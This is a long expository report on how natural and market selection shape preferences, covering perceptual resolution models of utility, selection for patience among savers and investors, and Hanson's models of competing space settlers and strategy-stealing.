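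Robson and Robalino use bins as a simple model of the smallest difference an agent can notice, though real brains presumably have no bins with sharp edges. They also describe experiments by William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz, who used two monkeys' choices between gambles to work out how much each monkey valued different amounts of juice. The curves were S-shaped, steepest in the middle, and the firing of dopamine neurons after an unexpected drink followed much the same shape. The bin model predicts this shape when middling rewards are the most common. The experiments support the idea that the brain represents value by a physical signal, but results from two monkeys can't show that selection produced the curve for the reason the model gives.

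### How many bins are worth having

The arithmetic is easiest when all values between 0 and 1 are equally common. Both rules then call for N bins of equal width. Two options share a bin with probability 1/N, differ on average by 1/(3N) when they do, and get confused half the time, so the expected loss is

L = 1/(6N²).

An extra bin reduces this by about 1/(3N³) when N is large. The table gives exact figures, in units of the fitness difference between the worst and best possible options.

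| Bins (N) | Expected loss | Gain from one more bin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.0017 | 0.00029 |
| 69 | 0.000035 | 0.00000099 |
| 100 | 0.000017 | 0.00000033 |

Extra bins have drawbacks. Samuelson and Swinkels mention the energy human brains consume, the danger infants' large heads pose to mothers in childbirth, and the long years of growing up. Nobody has measured how much a single bin lowers fitness, but suppose it is by one millionth of a unit. The agent should add bins until the fitness gained from the Nth bin, 1/(3N³), falls to that level, which happens at N ≈ 69.

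The best number also depends on how often the choice comes up. If an agent faces it m times in its life and each bin costs c over that life, then

N ≈ (m/3c)^(1/3).

A choice that comes up a thousand times as often therefore justifies only ten times as many bins. For one that comes up a thousandth as often, about seven bins are enough. When m is less than 8c, a second bin does more harm than good, and the agent does best to have no preference in the matter. Higher stakes have the same effect as greater frequency, and Robson and colleagues suggest that an agent might use more thresholds for an important decision and accept the extra burden. On this account, selection would make people discriminating about food, faces and allies, but would give them little innate ability to rank things their ancestors almost never had to choose between, such as constitutions for a distant galaxy.

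Selection is also weak near the best number of bins. In the example with one choice per life, an agent with 35 bins instead of 69 loses more fitness through mistakes but avoids the fitness penalty of 34 bins, so its net disadvantage is only about 0.007% per generation. After 10,000 generations, it would still have about 0.51 times as many descendants as an otherwise identical rival with 69 bins. Real populations might therefore keep a resolution well above or below the best one for a very long time, especially if they are small enough for chance to outweigh such differences.

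### A scale that moves

An arrangement of bins that suits one environment may be useless in another. Robson and colleagues describe a simple way for an agent to adjust its bins. Whenever an option falls into a bin, its edges move a small step towards each other. Bins that receive many options shrink and those that receive few widen, until every bin receives the same share of options. The agent doesn't need to know f or do any calculation.

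Robson and colleagues simulated an agent with nine movable thresholds over 100,000 periods. For the first 20,000, all values were equally common, and an outcome worth 0.5 gave the agent about half of its maximum utility. Then good outcomes became much more common, with density f = 5y⁴. Average utility rose sharply but fell back to its old level as the thresholds moved up. An outcome worth 0.5 now gave almost no utility, because only about 3% of outcomes were worse. Psychologists call this kind of return the hedonic treadmill. When Robson and colleagues used a rule that comes close to minimising lost fitness, average utility generally either stopped short of its old level or overshot it.

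Small steps place the thresholds more accurately, but large steps adjust them faster after a change. Robson and colleagues suggest that this trade-off is why people can take several years to get used to a new town but adapt quickly to the stakes in a game of poker. They also cite auction experiments in which people bid more for an item when the items they had recently seen were worth less. In a 1942 experiment by Leo Crespi, rats trained on small rewards ran faster towards a large one than rats that had received large rewards all along.

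Luis Rayo and Gary Becker took the idea further in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007). Their agent's utility has a fixed minimum and maximum, say 0 and 1, and the agent cannot distinguish between options whose expected utilities are too close. Under some simplifying assumptions, the best utility function is a single step, with a utility of 0 for outcomes below a threshold and 1 for the rest. The threshold is the most the agent could expect to achieve in its circumstances, so it rises when the agent's prospects improve.

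Such a crude scale can guide good choices because results depend partly on luck. Suppose that results follow a bell curve around the expected result of the agent's choice, with a standard deviation of 1. If the bar is set at the best expected result, an agent that chooses perfectly clears it 50% of the time, and one whose choice is worse by 0.1 clears it 46% of the time. If the bar were two units higher, the same error would lower the chance of clearing it only from 2.3% to 1.8%. An agent that cannot notice differences smaller than one percentage point would therefore detect the error only with the lower bar.

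Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, show that the single step becomes several if the agent knows something about its circumstances that its inherited scale cannot adjust for, such as whether the last harvest was good. Each state of the harvest then has its own step. In a special case they solve exactly, a step's height is proportional to the square root of its state's frequency, so a state four times as common gets a step twice as high.

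An agent with Rayo and Becker's scale has a fine-grained preference in the sense that a tiny difference at the bar takes it from misery to bliss. But the preference isn't very specific, because anything above the bar satisfies the agent completely, and the bar will fall if times get harder. The exact agent at the start of this report, who wants only one kind of society, has a standard that doesn't change with its prospects.

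### What guides a choice and what it feels like

If satisfaction resets, an agent may mispredict how satisfied it will be. David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found in 1998 that students in Michigan and California were about equally satisfied with their lives, although the Michigan students expected Californians to be happier. Kahneman and other psychologists distinguish decision utility, which guides a choice, from experienced utility, which is what the person feels afterwards. Schkade and Kahneman saw the gap between the two as a source of bad decisions.

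Robson and Samuelson argue that selection could favour a gap between the satisfaction an agent expects and the satisfaction it later feels. In their model, an agent makes two choices in turn, such as whether to move to California and then how much to surf. Before the move, its satisfaction is set relative to what the best overall plan should yield. After the first results are in, its satisfaction is reset relative to what it can now expect, so that its limited scale distinguishes well between the remaining options. An agent that foresaw this adjustment would not weigh its first choice properly, because it would know that its later satisfaction would not reflect how well that choice had turned out.

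In one of their examples, foreseeing the adjustment lowers an agent's fitness. The agent can invest an amount x between 0 and 1, which lowers its fitness by x² now and adds up to 2x later. If the early loss also reduces later fitness by x², total fitness is 2x − 2x². An agent that does not foresee the adjustment chooses x = 1/2 and ends up with a fitness of 1/2. An agent that does foresee it expects its scale to reset and absorb the early loss, so it considers only the 2x, chooses x = 1 and ends up with a fitness of 0.

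Robson and Samuelson therefore see no reason to think that people would make choices that better serve their fitness by attending to how they will feel. They add that conscious beings have no compelling moral reason to maximise fitness. Decision utility matters most for which preferences spread, since selection acts on what agents do. Feelings are an unreliable guide to decision utility. A person who is never satisfied for long may want something very exact, or may have quite ordinary wants and a standard for satisfaction that keeps rising.

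### When telling things apart becomes cheap

If each bin reduced fitness by a billionth of a unit instead of a millionth, the best number of bins would rise from 69 to about 693, and the remaining loss from confusing options would fall a hundredfold. This tenfold increase in resolution would add only a tiny amount of fitness, because an agent with 69 bins already loses so little.

Selection on the shape of the utility function would weaken as well. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, a survey by Alger and Weibull (2018), considers choices whose results depend only on what the agent does. If agents perceive their options without error, a type that maximises its own material success can displace any type that behaves differently, but it has no advantage over a type that makes the same choices from other preferences. Alger and Weibull note that perception errors can change this result.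 In the bin model, two agents may rank every outcome identically, yet the one whose bins are in the right places will make fewer mistakes. As errors become rarer, this advantage shrinks and only the ranking matters. Similarly, in Robson and Samuelson's model, an agent with vanishingly small errors in its second choice will choose correctly as long as more fitness gives it more expected utility, so it gains almost nothing from a scale that resets.

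Better discrimination alone would not make tastes for food or comfort unnecessary, because those tastes make up for a poor understanding of causes. An agent that can rank meals perfectly by flavour may still know nothing about nutrition. If causes also became easy to understand, selection would no longer favour these tastes as ends. But an agent that already had them could go on valuing good food for its own sake, as long as this did not interfere with its ability to compete.

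Like the tea taster described earlier, an agent with many bins can still be easy to please. Under the rule that minimises mistakes, an agent's utility for an outcome is roughly the share of outcomes that are worse. About a tenth of the outcomes it meets will therefore have at least 90% of the maximum utility, whether it has ten bins or ten thousand. More bins let it rank outcomes more exactly without reducing that share. Similarly, a wool buyer who can distinguish forty grades of fleece by touch may want only a comfortable old age from the trade, and could have that in any of a thousand villages.

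The ability to make fine distinctions makes some specific aims possible. An agent that wants one exact kind of society must be able to tell it from similar ones, at least by the time it has to choose between them. If this ability takes many resources to maintain, keeping it for a choice that may be thousands of years away reduces the agent's fitness without any immediate benefit. If it took few, most of that disadvantage would disappear, but an agent with an exact aim would still be no fitter than one with an easygoing aim.

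## Investors and savers: selection for patience

The strongest argument that competition does not select among tastes comes from economists who study markets. In their models, an investor's share of all wealth depends on how much it saves and how well it predicts, not on what it buys with the rest. In *Evolved Preferences*, a short message posted online, the economist Robin Hanson (1997) used this work to ask whether our descendants will want what we want. He relied on two papers, one about people who save for their descendants and one about investors. He guessed that the future would belong to "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians", meaning agents who copy themselves, wait a long time for rewards, avoid large gambles and revise their beliefs correctly as evidence comes in. Agents could fit this description whether or not they cared for chapels, opera or the colour blue.

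### Saving for descendants

Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, model a population that has grown as large as its environment can support. Only preferences with the highest possible fitness remain in equilibrium. People with these preferences act as if they gave equal weight to the welfare of an average person in every generation. They therefore follow the golden rule of saving, which is the rate that gives the highest steady level of consumption across generations (Collins 2013, *Natural selection and saving*). Collins adds that people in rich Western countries save much less than this, so the model either leaves something out or describes an equilibrium that they have not reached.

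According to Collins, Hansson and Stuart suggest that harsh environments select for people with a stronger taste for work and saving. Those are preferences about how to grow, and the model implies little about what people do with the proceeds.

A human child, however, carries only half of each parent's genes. Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), worked out what this does to patience. Suppose a mother can give up a little of her own chance of survival to improve her daughter's chance one generation later. A gene that inclines her to do so has a probability of 1/2 of being in the daughter, so it spreads only if the daughter gains at least twice what the mother loses. If a generation lasts T years and the population grows at rate ρ, the yearly interest rate that makes the sacrifice just worthwhile is

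i = (ln 2)/T + ρ.

Rogers takes T = 28.9 years, from the population of Taiwan in 1906, and assumes that early human populations hardly grew. This gives about 2.4% a year, which he considers reasonably close to real long-term interest rates. He also predicts that young adults should be less patient than their elders. The halving is Rogers's result, although Hanson's message credits it to Hansson and Stuart. Hansson and Stuart assumed that children are genetically identical to their parents, which makes the first term disappear.

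Rogers wrote only about genes, but the same reasoning suggests that selection favours more patience when tastes are passed on more reliably. If a taste has a chance r of surviving in each successor, the 2 in his formula becomes 1/r. With T unchanged and no population growth, the rate is 2.4% a year for r = 0.5, 0.36% for r = 0.9 and 0.035% for r = 0.99. An agent has far more reason to save for its successors if it can rely on them to share its aims. This is roughly why Hanson expected the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction to win once people could pass on information by means other than sex.

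### Which investors end up with the wealth

Lawrence Blume and David Easley's *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), the other paper Hanson used, compares rules for saving and investing. Blume and Easley summarise its main result in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). Each trader saves a fraction of its wealth in every period and divides the savings among assets, each of which pays off in only one possible state of the world. If one trader's rule gives its share of total wealth the highest expected growth rate, that trader eventually owns everything. A trader can achieve this by saving at least as large a fraction as anyone else and dividing the savings in proportion to the true probabilities of the states. Such a trader acts as if its utility were the logarithm of its consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility.

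A coin game shows why the logarithm matters. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a correct bet pays back double. A cautious gambler puts 60% of its wealth on heads and 40% on tails every time, so its wealth grows by a fifth after heads and shrinks by a fifth after tails. A bold gambler puts 80% on heads and 20% on tails. The bold gambler's average return is 12% per toss, against 4% for the cautious one. But after ten tosses with six heads, the most likely number, the cautious gambler has 1.22 times its original wealth and the bold one has 0.43 times. The bold gambler's average is high only because of a few very lucky runs, and in the long run its wealth almost certainly shrinks to a tiny fraction of the cautious gambler's.

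The bold gambler need not be irrational, since it may just care about the average. Accordingly, Blume and Easley found that traders with irrational rules can drive out rational ones. So in this model, the shape of a trader's utility function affects its survival. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, points out that the result about logarithms compares traders with the same savings rule. If nobody maximises the expected logarithm, the best predictors may not prosper most.

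Sandroni instead compared traders who are equally patient and who choose for themselves how much to save. He found that if at least one trader has correct beliefs, every trader who survives has them. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a much wider class of economies and found that survival depends only on patience and beliefs. Their theorem requires complete markets, in which traders can buy and sell claims on every possible future event, and a total supply of goods that stays within fixed limits.

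Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, set out the argument for a fixed number of traders who live for ever and consume a single good. Trader i has a discount factor β_i between 0 and 1, the weight it gives to the next period's utility relative to this one's. If two traders both have correct beliefs, they will trade until

u_1′(c_1)/u_2′(c_2) = κ(β_2/β_1)^t.

Here c_i is what trader i consumes in period t, u_i′ is the value it places on a little more consumption, and κ depends on the traders' initial wealth. If trader 1 is more patient, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero over time. Trader 1 cannot consume more than the whole supply, so u_1′ cannot fall to zero. Therefore u_2′ must rise without limit, which happens only if trader 2's consumption falls towards zero. The argument assumes that each extra unit is worth less to a trader than the one before, and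 that the value of an extra unit rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. It assumes nothing else about the shape of the utility functions.

With logarithmic utility, u′ = 1/c, so the ratio of the traders' consumption changes in proportion to (β_2/β_1)^t. If β_1 = 0.99 and β_2 = 0.98, then after 500 periods

(0.98/0.99)^500 ≈ 0.006.

After 500 periods, the less patient trader's consumption relative to its rival's has fallen to about 0.6% of its starting value. The whole difference comes from spending, since the patient trader spends 1% of its wealth each period and the impatient one spends 2%. If both traders' utility curved more sharply, with u′ = 1/c², the figure after 500 periods would be about 8%, and it would take 1,000 periods to reach 0.6%. The shape of the utility function therefore affects only how quickly the impatient trader vanishes.

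Accurate beliefs can make up for some impatience. Blume and Easley define a survival index,

s_i = log β_i − Σ_s ρ_s log(ρ_s/ρ_is),

where ρ_s is the true probability of state s and ρ_is is the probability that trader i assigns to it. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and grows as they get worse. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes. The table gives the index for four traders who bet on a fair coin.

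| Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | Survival index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50% | −0.010 |
| 0.99 | 55% | −0.015 |
| 0.98 | 50% | −0.020 |
| 0.99 | 60% | −0.030 |

A patient trader who slightly overestimates the chance of heads beats an impatient trader who estimates it correctly, but loses if the error is large enough. This matters for agents with strong tastes, because people often believe what they would like to be true. If a patient investor loves a certain kind of town and so overestimates how many others will pay to live there, it could lose its fortune to a less patient investor who doesn't share that love.

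These traders have no specific tastes, because there is only one good to consume. Applying the theorem to such tastes is an inference, though a simple one if utility is logarithmic. Suppose one trader eats bread and another enjoys only one rare honey, at price p per jar. If the honey lover spends x, its utility is log(x/p), which equals log x − log p. The price is a separate term, so it doesn't affect how much the trader chooses to spend. If the two traders are equally patient and have the same beliefs, their relative wealth stays constant even if the honey lover can buy very little honey, so selection on wealth would leave both tastes in place. With other utility functions, a rising or falling price of honey could change how much its lover saves.

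### Where the shape of utility matters

Incomplete markets can reverse the result. Suppose some traders are far too optimistic about an asset, and no available contract lets anyone bet directly against them. They push up the asset's price, so a trader with accurate beliefs expects a poor return on it and spends more now. The optimists keep saving and eventually own nearly everything. Blume and Easley constructed examples like this, in which the shape of traders' utility functions can also affect who survives. The contracts that an agent with very fine-grained preferences most needs may well be missing. For example, nobody today sells a contract that pays out if a society with particular laws and music exists in 10,000 years.

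Economic growth causes a different problem, because it can let a less patient trader take over from a more patient one. Let γ measure how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as an agent gets richer, so that doubling its consumption divides the value of a further unit by 2^γ. Logarithmic utility has γ = 1. If total supply grows at rate g per period, Blume and Easley's index gains the term (1 − γ)g. Suppose g = 2% and both traders have correct beliefs. A patient trader with β = 0.99 and γ = 2 has an index of about −0.030. A less patient trader with β = 0.98 and γ = 1 has an index of about −0.020 and takes over. The patient trader expects to be richer later, when extra consumption will be worth little to it, so it has less reason to save.

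Kogan, Ross and colleagues find that markets eliminate people who make worse forecasts if either total supply or relative risk aversion stays within bounds. They also find that this result can't be extended much beyond these cases.

Growth therefore makes it important how much an agent values having more of what it likes. One agent might want a single perfect village and care little about anything after that, while another wants as many perfect villages as possible and values the thousandth nearly as much as the first. Both are equally exact about what counts as a perfect village, but if the model applies to them, the second will save more in a growing economy and outlast the first. An easygoing agent may also want one pleasant village or a million, so this pressure favours ambition whether or not an agent's preferences are exact.

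Attitudes to risk can also eliminate a trader. Blume and Easley describe work by Scott Condie on traders who dislike not knowing the odds and judge every investment by the worst probabilities they consider possible. Such traders vanish when they compete with expected-utility maximisers who have correct beliefs, if the economy as a whole carries risk and the true odds lie well inside the range they consider. If the economy carries no overall risk, they can survive by holding safe assets. An agent that insisted on a guarantee of getting exactly what it wanted might likewise turn down profitable risks.

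Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found, as Blume and Easley report, that a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends will eventually fail, however good its business. Such a firm pays out everything above a certain level of reserves, and at some point a run of losses exhausts those reserves. A firm that keeps more of its earnings has some chance of lasting for ever. The owners may be right to prefer the dividends, but after a long time nearly all the surviving firms may be ones that did not maximise expected dividends.

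### Agents who can wait

A similar argument applies outside markets. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the first agent starts making people happy right away, its rival could take all the land. It does better to gather resources as fast as the rival does, or to join with others to stop the rival's expansion, and to spend its resources on making people happy later. If such strategy-stealing works perfectly, selection favours patience but no particular aim, at least among agents that care enough about the distant future.

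People who care about the distant future have more reason to shape it. Patient investors accumulate more wealth, parents who want to influence later generations may have more children, and politicians who care about the next century can give up victories today for influence over institutions that last. People who care only about their own lifetimes don't compete for this long-term influence. Over a thousand years, this process could give most influence to people who cared what the world would be like at the end of that time, whether they wanted universal happiness, a particular liturgy or a larger family.

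Hanson goes further in a later essay, *Long Views Are Competitive*, where he concludes that people who take long views should think much more about competition and less about what they would like the future to be. Someone planning for a decade can't ignore work and food or betray friends, as someone planning only for the next 24 hours can. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the year but may not survive several decades. Hanson's argument fits well with strategy-stealing, but it implies that agents with long plans have little freedom in how they pursue them.

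History offers few examples of exact, far-sighted agents who outgrew their rivals, but this is weak evidence against the argument because two conditions have been missing. The first is planning towards distant goals. Animals rarely work backwards from such a goal and mostly follow immediate drives. Organisations are often similar, and those that like expansion for its own sake tend to expand more readily than those that would have to value it as a means. The second is reliable inheritance. Parents cannot copy their values into their children, and a charitable foundation has to hire new staff, so its aims gradually shift towards those of the people it can hire. If a taste rarely survives three generations, selection has little time to act on it.

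Where agents can plan and pass on their aims, a specific taste might even make them behave more patiently. Consider an agent with a discount factor of 0.98 a year who can earn 1% a year, and who values each extra unit of spending on a given thing equally. From today's point of view, a pound spent after t years of investment is worth

(0.98 × 1.01)^t.

This is about 0.36 after a century. If the society the exact agent wants will not be possible for another hundred years, the agent should wait as long as it values the best available near miss at less than 36% of that society. An easygoing agent with the same discount factor might value the near miss at 90% and buy it now. After a century of waiting, the exact agent's capital has grown 2.7 times. It gains this advantage because what it wants is unavailable, and the advantage ends when it buys what it wants.

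Spending is a more lasting problem for strategy-stealing. If competition never stops, there may be no safe time to switch from growth to chapels. An agent that spends even 1% of its capital a year on them will eventually fall far behind a rival that earns the same return but likes growth for its own sake and spends nothing. The agent could keep up by never building a chapel, but then its taste would have no effect on the world. It needs competition to end eventually or its rivals to spend too. Any agent that wants something other than growth has this disadvantage, however easy it is to please.

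### The price of reliable successors

The traders in Blume and Easley's model live for ever and their preferences never change. Real agents have successors, and an agent that puts off pursuing its aims must make sure that whoever eventually spends the money still shares them. This may mean giving up opportunities. A ruler who trusts no colony to stay loyal will found few colonies, and a believer who fears losing his faith may avoid books that would teach him something useful. An agent that is happy for any vigorous successor to inherit can try out new kinds of mind, send its heirs far away and let them learn from strangers. If such boldness helps agents compete, their values will affect how well they do, and selection will favour values that need little protection.

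Carelessness is not free either, because an agent whose successors all have different values soon has no heirs in the relevant sense. Selection should therefore favour some intermediate amount of checking, and a made-up example shows how this amount might depend on taste. Suppose that spending a share k of its growth in each generation on checking its successors leaves an agent with a fraction a/k who no longer share its aims. The agent's total loss per generation is

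k + a/k,

which is smallest when k is the square root of a. For an exact agent with a equal to one in a million, the best k is 0.1%, and the total loss is 0.2% per generation. Now suppose that an easygoing agent would still be content with 99 of every 100 successors whom the exact agent would disown. Its a is a hundred times smaller, so its total loss is only 0.02%. After 1,000 generations, the exact agent's heirs would have about 17% as much, relative to the easygoing agent's, as they had at the start.

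On these assumptions, an agent that is a hundred times as exact loses only ten times as much, but the loss recurs in every generation. Strategy-stealing doesn't help, because the exact agent cannot copy its rival's relaxed attitude to successors without giving up what it wants. Exactness here affects how the agent grows, even though its preference concerns only the distant future.

The size of this disadvantage depends on how hard the aim is to check. A preference can be specific but simple, like the diamond maximiser's, and a short goal might be easier to copy and inspect than a long list of human values. An artificial agent might also keep its goal in a separate component and pass it on unchanged while improving everything else. However, powerful systems may not divide into such separate components, and a successor that inherits an intact description of the goal may still not act on it.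 The record of human societies does not show that strict control of values is an advantage. The most powerful societies today are not those that try hardest to make every citizen believe the same things, although many other differences could explain their success.

Even if the guarantee takes few resources and agents eventually learn to copy the best growth strategies, exact tastes might disappear before they do. An agent can grow quickly because it likes the things that make it grow, or because it plans well enough to do them without liking them. One merchant may bargain every day simply because he loves it, while another hates it but bargains just as well so that his great-grandchildren can build a chapel. Adaptive values and strategic skill can substitute for each other, and competition removes agents who have too little of both.

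While agents are short-sighted, selection will therefore act mainly on what they like. Later, when nearly all the survivors plan well, it will act mainly on skill and patience, and differences in final preferences will matter less. The number of generations between these two periods could decide whether an exact taste survives. If the taste reduces growth by 1% per generation until its holders learn to plan around it, their share relative to otherwise identical rivals falls to 61% of its starting value after 50 generations, and to almost nothing after 1,000. Learning to plan after that could stop the decline but would not restore the lost share. Even skilled planners may fall behind if rivals can claim land permanently while the planners wait, as might happen during the settlement of space.

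## Settlers competing for space

Where land goes permanently to whoever arrives first, an agent that stops to enjoy its gains may find nothing left to claim. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) considers an extreme case, in which settlers spread from star to star. To explain why astronomers see no trace of other civilisations, Hanson asked who would be at the edge of a wave of colonisation that had been moving outwards for a very long time. In his model, nobody owns a star system before reaching it, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim against settlers travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

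### Why the fastest take the leading edge

Hanson pictures space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. Settlers send out seeds, which are craft able to turn raw materials into a working colony. A seed that reaches an oasis builds up resources there for a time s and then spends them on N new seeds, which fly a distance x at speed v. Most of these break down or hit something on the way. If A seeds must set out for one to arrive on average, each colony founds

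G = N/A

colonies in the next generation. A generation lasts s + x/v, and dividing x by this time gives the speed of the advance.

Settlers choose how long to stay, how many seeds to send, and how fast, sturdy and far-ranging to make them. Suppose each colony at the edge founded two more, so that G = 2. Some of their descendants could then leave a little earlier or fly a little further, lose more seeds and still keep up their numbers. They would pull ahead and become the new edge. This can continue until G = 1, when only one seed from each oasis survives to found a colony, and a lineage with any faster policy would die out. Everyone at the edge then descends from settlers who moved at about the highest speed they could sustain, whatever their reasons for hurrying.

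The same reasoning determines many details of their behaviour. If the risk per light-year is constant, settlers at the edge launch their seeds only once growth at the oasis has begun to slow. They also put a lot of resources into making the seeds sturdy. If a trillion ordinary seeds must set out for one to arrive, halving the risk per light-year reduces the number needed to its square root, a million.

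Hanson does not use the model to estimate how much a taste would slow a colony's expansion, but it is easy to extend. Suppose a colony could launch a million seeds but spends 1% of its resources on something that does nothing for expansion, and so launches 990,000. If its descendants do the same and fly as far as their rivals, each colony founds 1% fewer new colonies than a rival colony does. After 1,000 generations they have 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, as many colonies as the rivals. They could instead keep up their numbers by making each flight about 0.07% shorter. They would then be less than one flight behind after 1,000 generations, but the rivals would already have taken the best oases.

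### Life at the frontier and behind it

Hanson's 2008 essay *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* describes how such settlers might live a million years from now. He assumes that technology has stopped improving and is the same for everyone, that no aliens stand in the way, and that an established colony can fend off takeover with few resources. He thinks there is at least a 5% chance that this picture fits at least 5% of our descendants.

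He also assumes that nobody has brought the settlers under control before they scatter. A strong central government might hold everyone to a slow pace. But once enough settlers with different aims are far enough away, the government can't threaten or reward them in time to change what they do.

The settlers at the frontier devote few resources to luxuries. They use up each oasis as fast as they can, without regard for what happens there after their seeds have gone. Hanson finds it hard to say what music, art or languages they would have. His model gives no reason why one style of music should beat another if both take the same resources. But he suggests that tiny differences in strategy, which we would hardly notice, might matter greatly to the settlers and become part of their group identities.

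Even the best settlers have accidents and fall behind. Those who give up too easily eventually leave few descendants near the frontier, so selection favours settlers who keep trying to catch up, if necessary by taking large risks with their speed. In the 1998 paper, Hanson concluded that the regions behind the frontier would be almost deserted. He compared the wave of settlement to a fire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks. Resources that cannot support rapid growth, which might include most starlight and most of the matter in stars, would remain unused.

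The 2008 essay allows for much more activity in the interior. A colony can occasionally leave a few settlers behind with a tiny share of its resources without noticeably slowing its lineage. Those settlers can develop the oasis, send seeds to deserted neighbours and hold all these oases against latecomers. Most of the settled universe could then belong to descendants of settlers who stopped racing. Because selection acts only weakly against leaving people behind, Hanson thinks these settlers' behaviour could be "somewhat arbitrary". They might therefore have very fine-grained preferences, as long as those preferences had not slowed their ancestors and had lasted through the journey.

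A second wave of slower settlers could also live on what the first had ignored. Hanson's earlier paper mentions this possibility without modelling it. If the second wave starts from the same place and moves at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, it reaches less than half the volume, because volume grows with the cube of distance. A settler who wants to spend a billion years building around a dim star may face little competition for that star.

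### Expanding first and spending later

Settlers with aims besides spreading can use strategy-stealing, as patient investors can, and postpone those aims until the race is over. For example, a civilisation that wants to fill star systems with people leading happy lives could copy the probes of a neighbour that wants only to spread, and program its copies to start creating happy lives once they had settled the most distant reachable galaxies.

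This instruction would add very little weight. A probe that must navigate, repair itself and build factories might carry many exabytes of data. A billionth of one exabyte is a gigabyte, enough for the text of about a thousand long novels, so even an elaborate aim would fit. The probe could also carry a simple order to obey messages that arrive later. If the addition slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall 0.01 light-years behind while its rivals travelled 10 billion. Chance differences in the spacing of stars would matter far more. These figures are guesses, but the length of the instruction would affect the race only if they were wrong by many orders of magnitude.

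The timing of when settlers start using resources for their aims matters much more. Settlers who set aside 1% at every step end up with the 0.004% calculated above, while those who set aside nothing until settlement is complete hold as much as their rivals and can then devote all of it to their aims. They lose nothing by waiting if they don't need the resources earlier and can keep what they have claimed.

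Waiting works because the race for galaxies eventually ends. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, and only those within some billions of light-years are potentially accessible. As fewer of these remain unclaimed, settlers gain less from burning resources for extra speed, and those with other aims can begin to save. If the supply of unclaimed galaxies were unlimited, even a handicap of one part in a trillion would eventually let faster rivals surround the slower settlers.

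The plan also requires self-control, and the instruction has to survive many rounds of copying. Genes would mutate over so many generations, but digital probes can compare several copies of an instruction and correct errors. It is harder to make sure that successors will act on the instruction when the time comes, a problem that investors with distant plans also face.

### Rivals who like the race itself

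Everyone in such a race would prefer to avoid much of the waste. A settler who wants cathedrals and one who wants paperclips may each burn galaxies only because the other does. They would have more left to build with if they both slowed down, so they have a reason to make an agreement and enforce it.

No such agreement is possible with settlers who value expansion and consumption for their own sake, sometimes called locusts. Suppose that burning a galaxy gives a settler a 30% chance of reaching another one before its rivals. A cathedral builder would lose 0.7 galaxies on average, so it declines. A locust has no other use for the galaxy and burns it. The cathedral builder could copy this strategy, but only by destroying the material it needs for cathedrals.

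How much the locusts gain depends on physics. If probes can get close to their maximum speed with modest resources, burning a galaxy hardly helps. War could give the locusts a more lasting advantage. If settled galaxies are hard to defend, other settlers must keep putting resources into weapons after the last galaxy has been claimed, and may never be able to build safely. Hanson assumes that taking over a colony uses more resources than the colony is worth, but he allows that weapons able to destroy one from far away might require few resources.

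Strategy-stealing can fail in several other ways:

- A settler may have scruples about lying, stealing or breaking agreements, while its rivals have none.
- The most competitive way to expand may involve tyranny or misery, which the settler wants to avoid for its own sake.
- The settler may have to protect fragile people, whom its enemies can threaten.
- It may spend more than others on keeping its successors' values unchanged.
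- Its values may be harder to spread by persuasion.
- It may stop to think about what it wants, while less cautious rivals leave at once and perhaps make mistakes by their own standards.

Agents without fine-grained preferences can have any of these handicaps too. A settler who would be content with almost any happy society may refuse to lie, while one who wants a universe full of identical statues may have no scruples. Scruples also put settlers at a disadvantage only if they meet rivals who lack them.

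### Concern about suffering

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (Buhler, 2023), an essay on the values of space-faring civilisations, generalises Hanson's idea. Some values encourage expansion more than others, so the agents who control the most resources should tend to have values that favour expansion. Selection can happen within a civilisation, as its more expansionist members outcompete the rest, or between civilisations that meet in space. Buhler expects selection within civilisations to matter much more, because there is more room for it there, unless something fixes a civilisation's values early on.

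Buhler calls the thesis trivially true and is unsure how strong the effect would be. He recognises that agents with very different aims could all settle space first and pursue those aims later. But he expects concern about suffering to be a particular handicap, because some suffering would have to be prevented during the expansion itself. For example, the most efficient control systems for probes and factories might be able to suffer. Wars with other settlers may also cause suffering, so a humane civilisation has to think about how to avoid them before it meets anyone.

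Humane settlers also have more to fear from errors in copying their values. Minds capable of great joy may differ only slightly from minds capable of great misery, so a small error could produce something worse than an empty galaxy. Settlers who want joy and don't mind misery have less reason to worry about this risk. People who worry a lot about suffering also tend to doubt whether anyone should settle space.

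On this argument, a preference can slow expansion without being very specific. Someone who would welcome any future free of misery would accept a huge variety of societies, but is still at a disadvantage because expansion itself may cause misery.

Readers who commented on Buhler's essay gave several reasons to expect weak selection. One observed that the people now trying to control advanced AI seem keener on power than average, but not drastically. Buhler replied that the race for space has not started yet. Another reader pointed out that eager settlers gain little if even half-hearted ones can travel at almost the speed of light. A third compared technological progress to climbing a mountain, where settlers who reject one route on moral grounds fall behind only if no other route leads to the top.

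### Descendants who want descendants

Hanson later made the broader prediction, in *On Evolved Values* (2021), that with enough further evolution our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants. Humans today have what he calls a big mess of habits and desires, which they understand poorly. A mind that reasons directly from the aim of having more descendants should cope better with unfamiliar environments than one that relies on inherited tastes for food or status.

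Hanson thinks this would hold for biological and artificial descendants, and under many kinds of society. If mobs punished anyone who broke their norms, selection would favour people who pleased the mob. If a government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour people who gained influence over the government. In each case, the people who succeeded would treat pleasing others as a means to having descendants.

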